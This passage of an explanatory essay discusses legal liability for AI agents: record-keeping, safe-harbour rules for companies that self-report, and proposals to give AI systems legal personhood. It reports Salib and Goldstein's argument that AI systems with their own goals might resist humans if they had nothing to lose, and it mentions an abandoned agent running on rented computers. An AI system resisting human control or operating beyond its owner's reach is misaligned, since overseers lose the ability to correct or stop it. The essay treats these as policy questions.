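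Bryson's rule gives companies a more direct reason to keep records, because they use those records to defend themselves. But companies will put the most effort into the records that make them look careful.

Legislators can also protect a company that reports on itself. Since the 1970s, American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days have usually avoided a penalty for it, provided there was no accident or crime. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommended something similar in its final report, but the recommendation has not changed the law. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the proposal would stop regulators from using the information in certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found.

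Such protection should cover the report but not the logs behind it. Otherwise, a company could shield the most damaging evidence against it by reporting it. Victims should still be free to sue. The protection should also apply only if the company reports within a short deadline. OpenAI would have missed such a deadline with its 12-week-old Medicare breach, unless the deadline was counted from when the company noticed the breach.

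### Making the agent itself liable

All these rules put the burden on people and companies. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the legal status of "electronic persons", so that the robots themselves could be responsible for damage they caused.

Bryson rejects legal personhood for AI because a machine doesn't suffer from penalties as people do, and she calls AI legal persons "the ultimate shell company". If the shop could register its refund agent as a person with 1,000 euros in its account, a customer who won a judgment for 20,000 euros would collect only 1,000. The shop would then register another agent.

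Defenders of the idea can reply that the law already treats companies as persons, although a company feels nothing. Victims need someone to sue and money to collect. If the agent had to carry its own fund or insurance, Maria would not have to work out which of four parties made the mistake. The case is strongest for an agent that nobody can trace to an owner, such as a copy of a freely available model that someone started on rented computers and then abandoned. A court may have no human within reach, but it could seize whatever the agent had earned.

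In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein go further, arguing that future AI systems with goals of their own should have limited rights to make contracts, own property and sue. They argue that these rights would give such systems a reason to keep the peace, because without them the systems would have nothing to lose by resisting humans. This answers Bryson's point about suffering more directly than the comparison with companies does, because a system may not have to suffer to be deterred, as long as it pursues something it could lose.

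Their argument depends on systems that plan over long periods and respond to the threat of a fine. The refund agent has no property and no goal of acquiring any, and the shop can copy or delete it at will. Fining it would deter only the shop, which the court could fine directly. The fund is the most useful part of the proposal, and legislators can require it without creating a new legal person, just as most countries require motorists to buy insurance. By 2020 the European Parliament had also concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. A court could treat the abandoned agent's earnings as ownerless property and use them to pay the victims, though it would still have to find the money.
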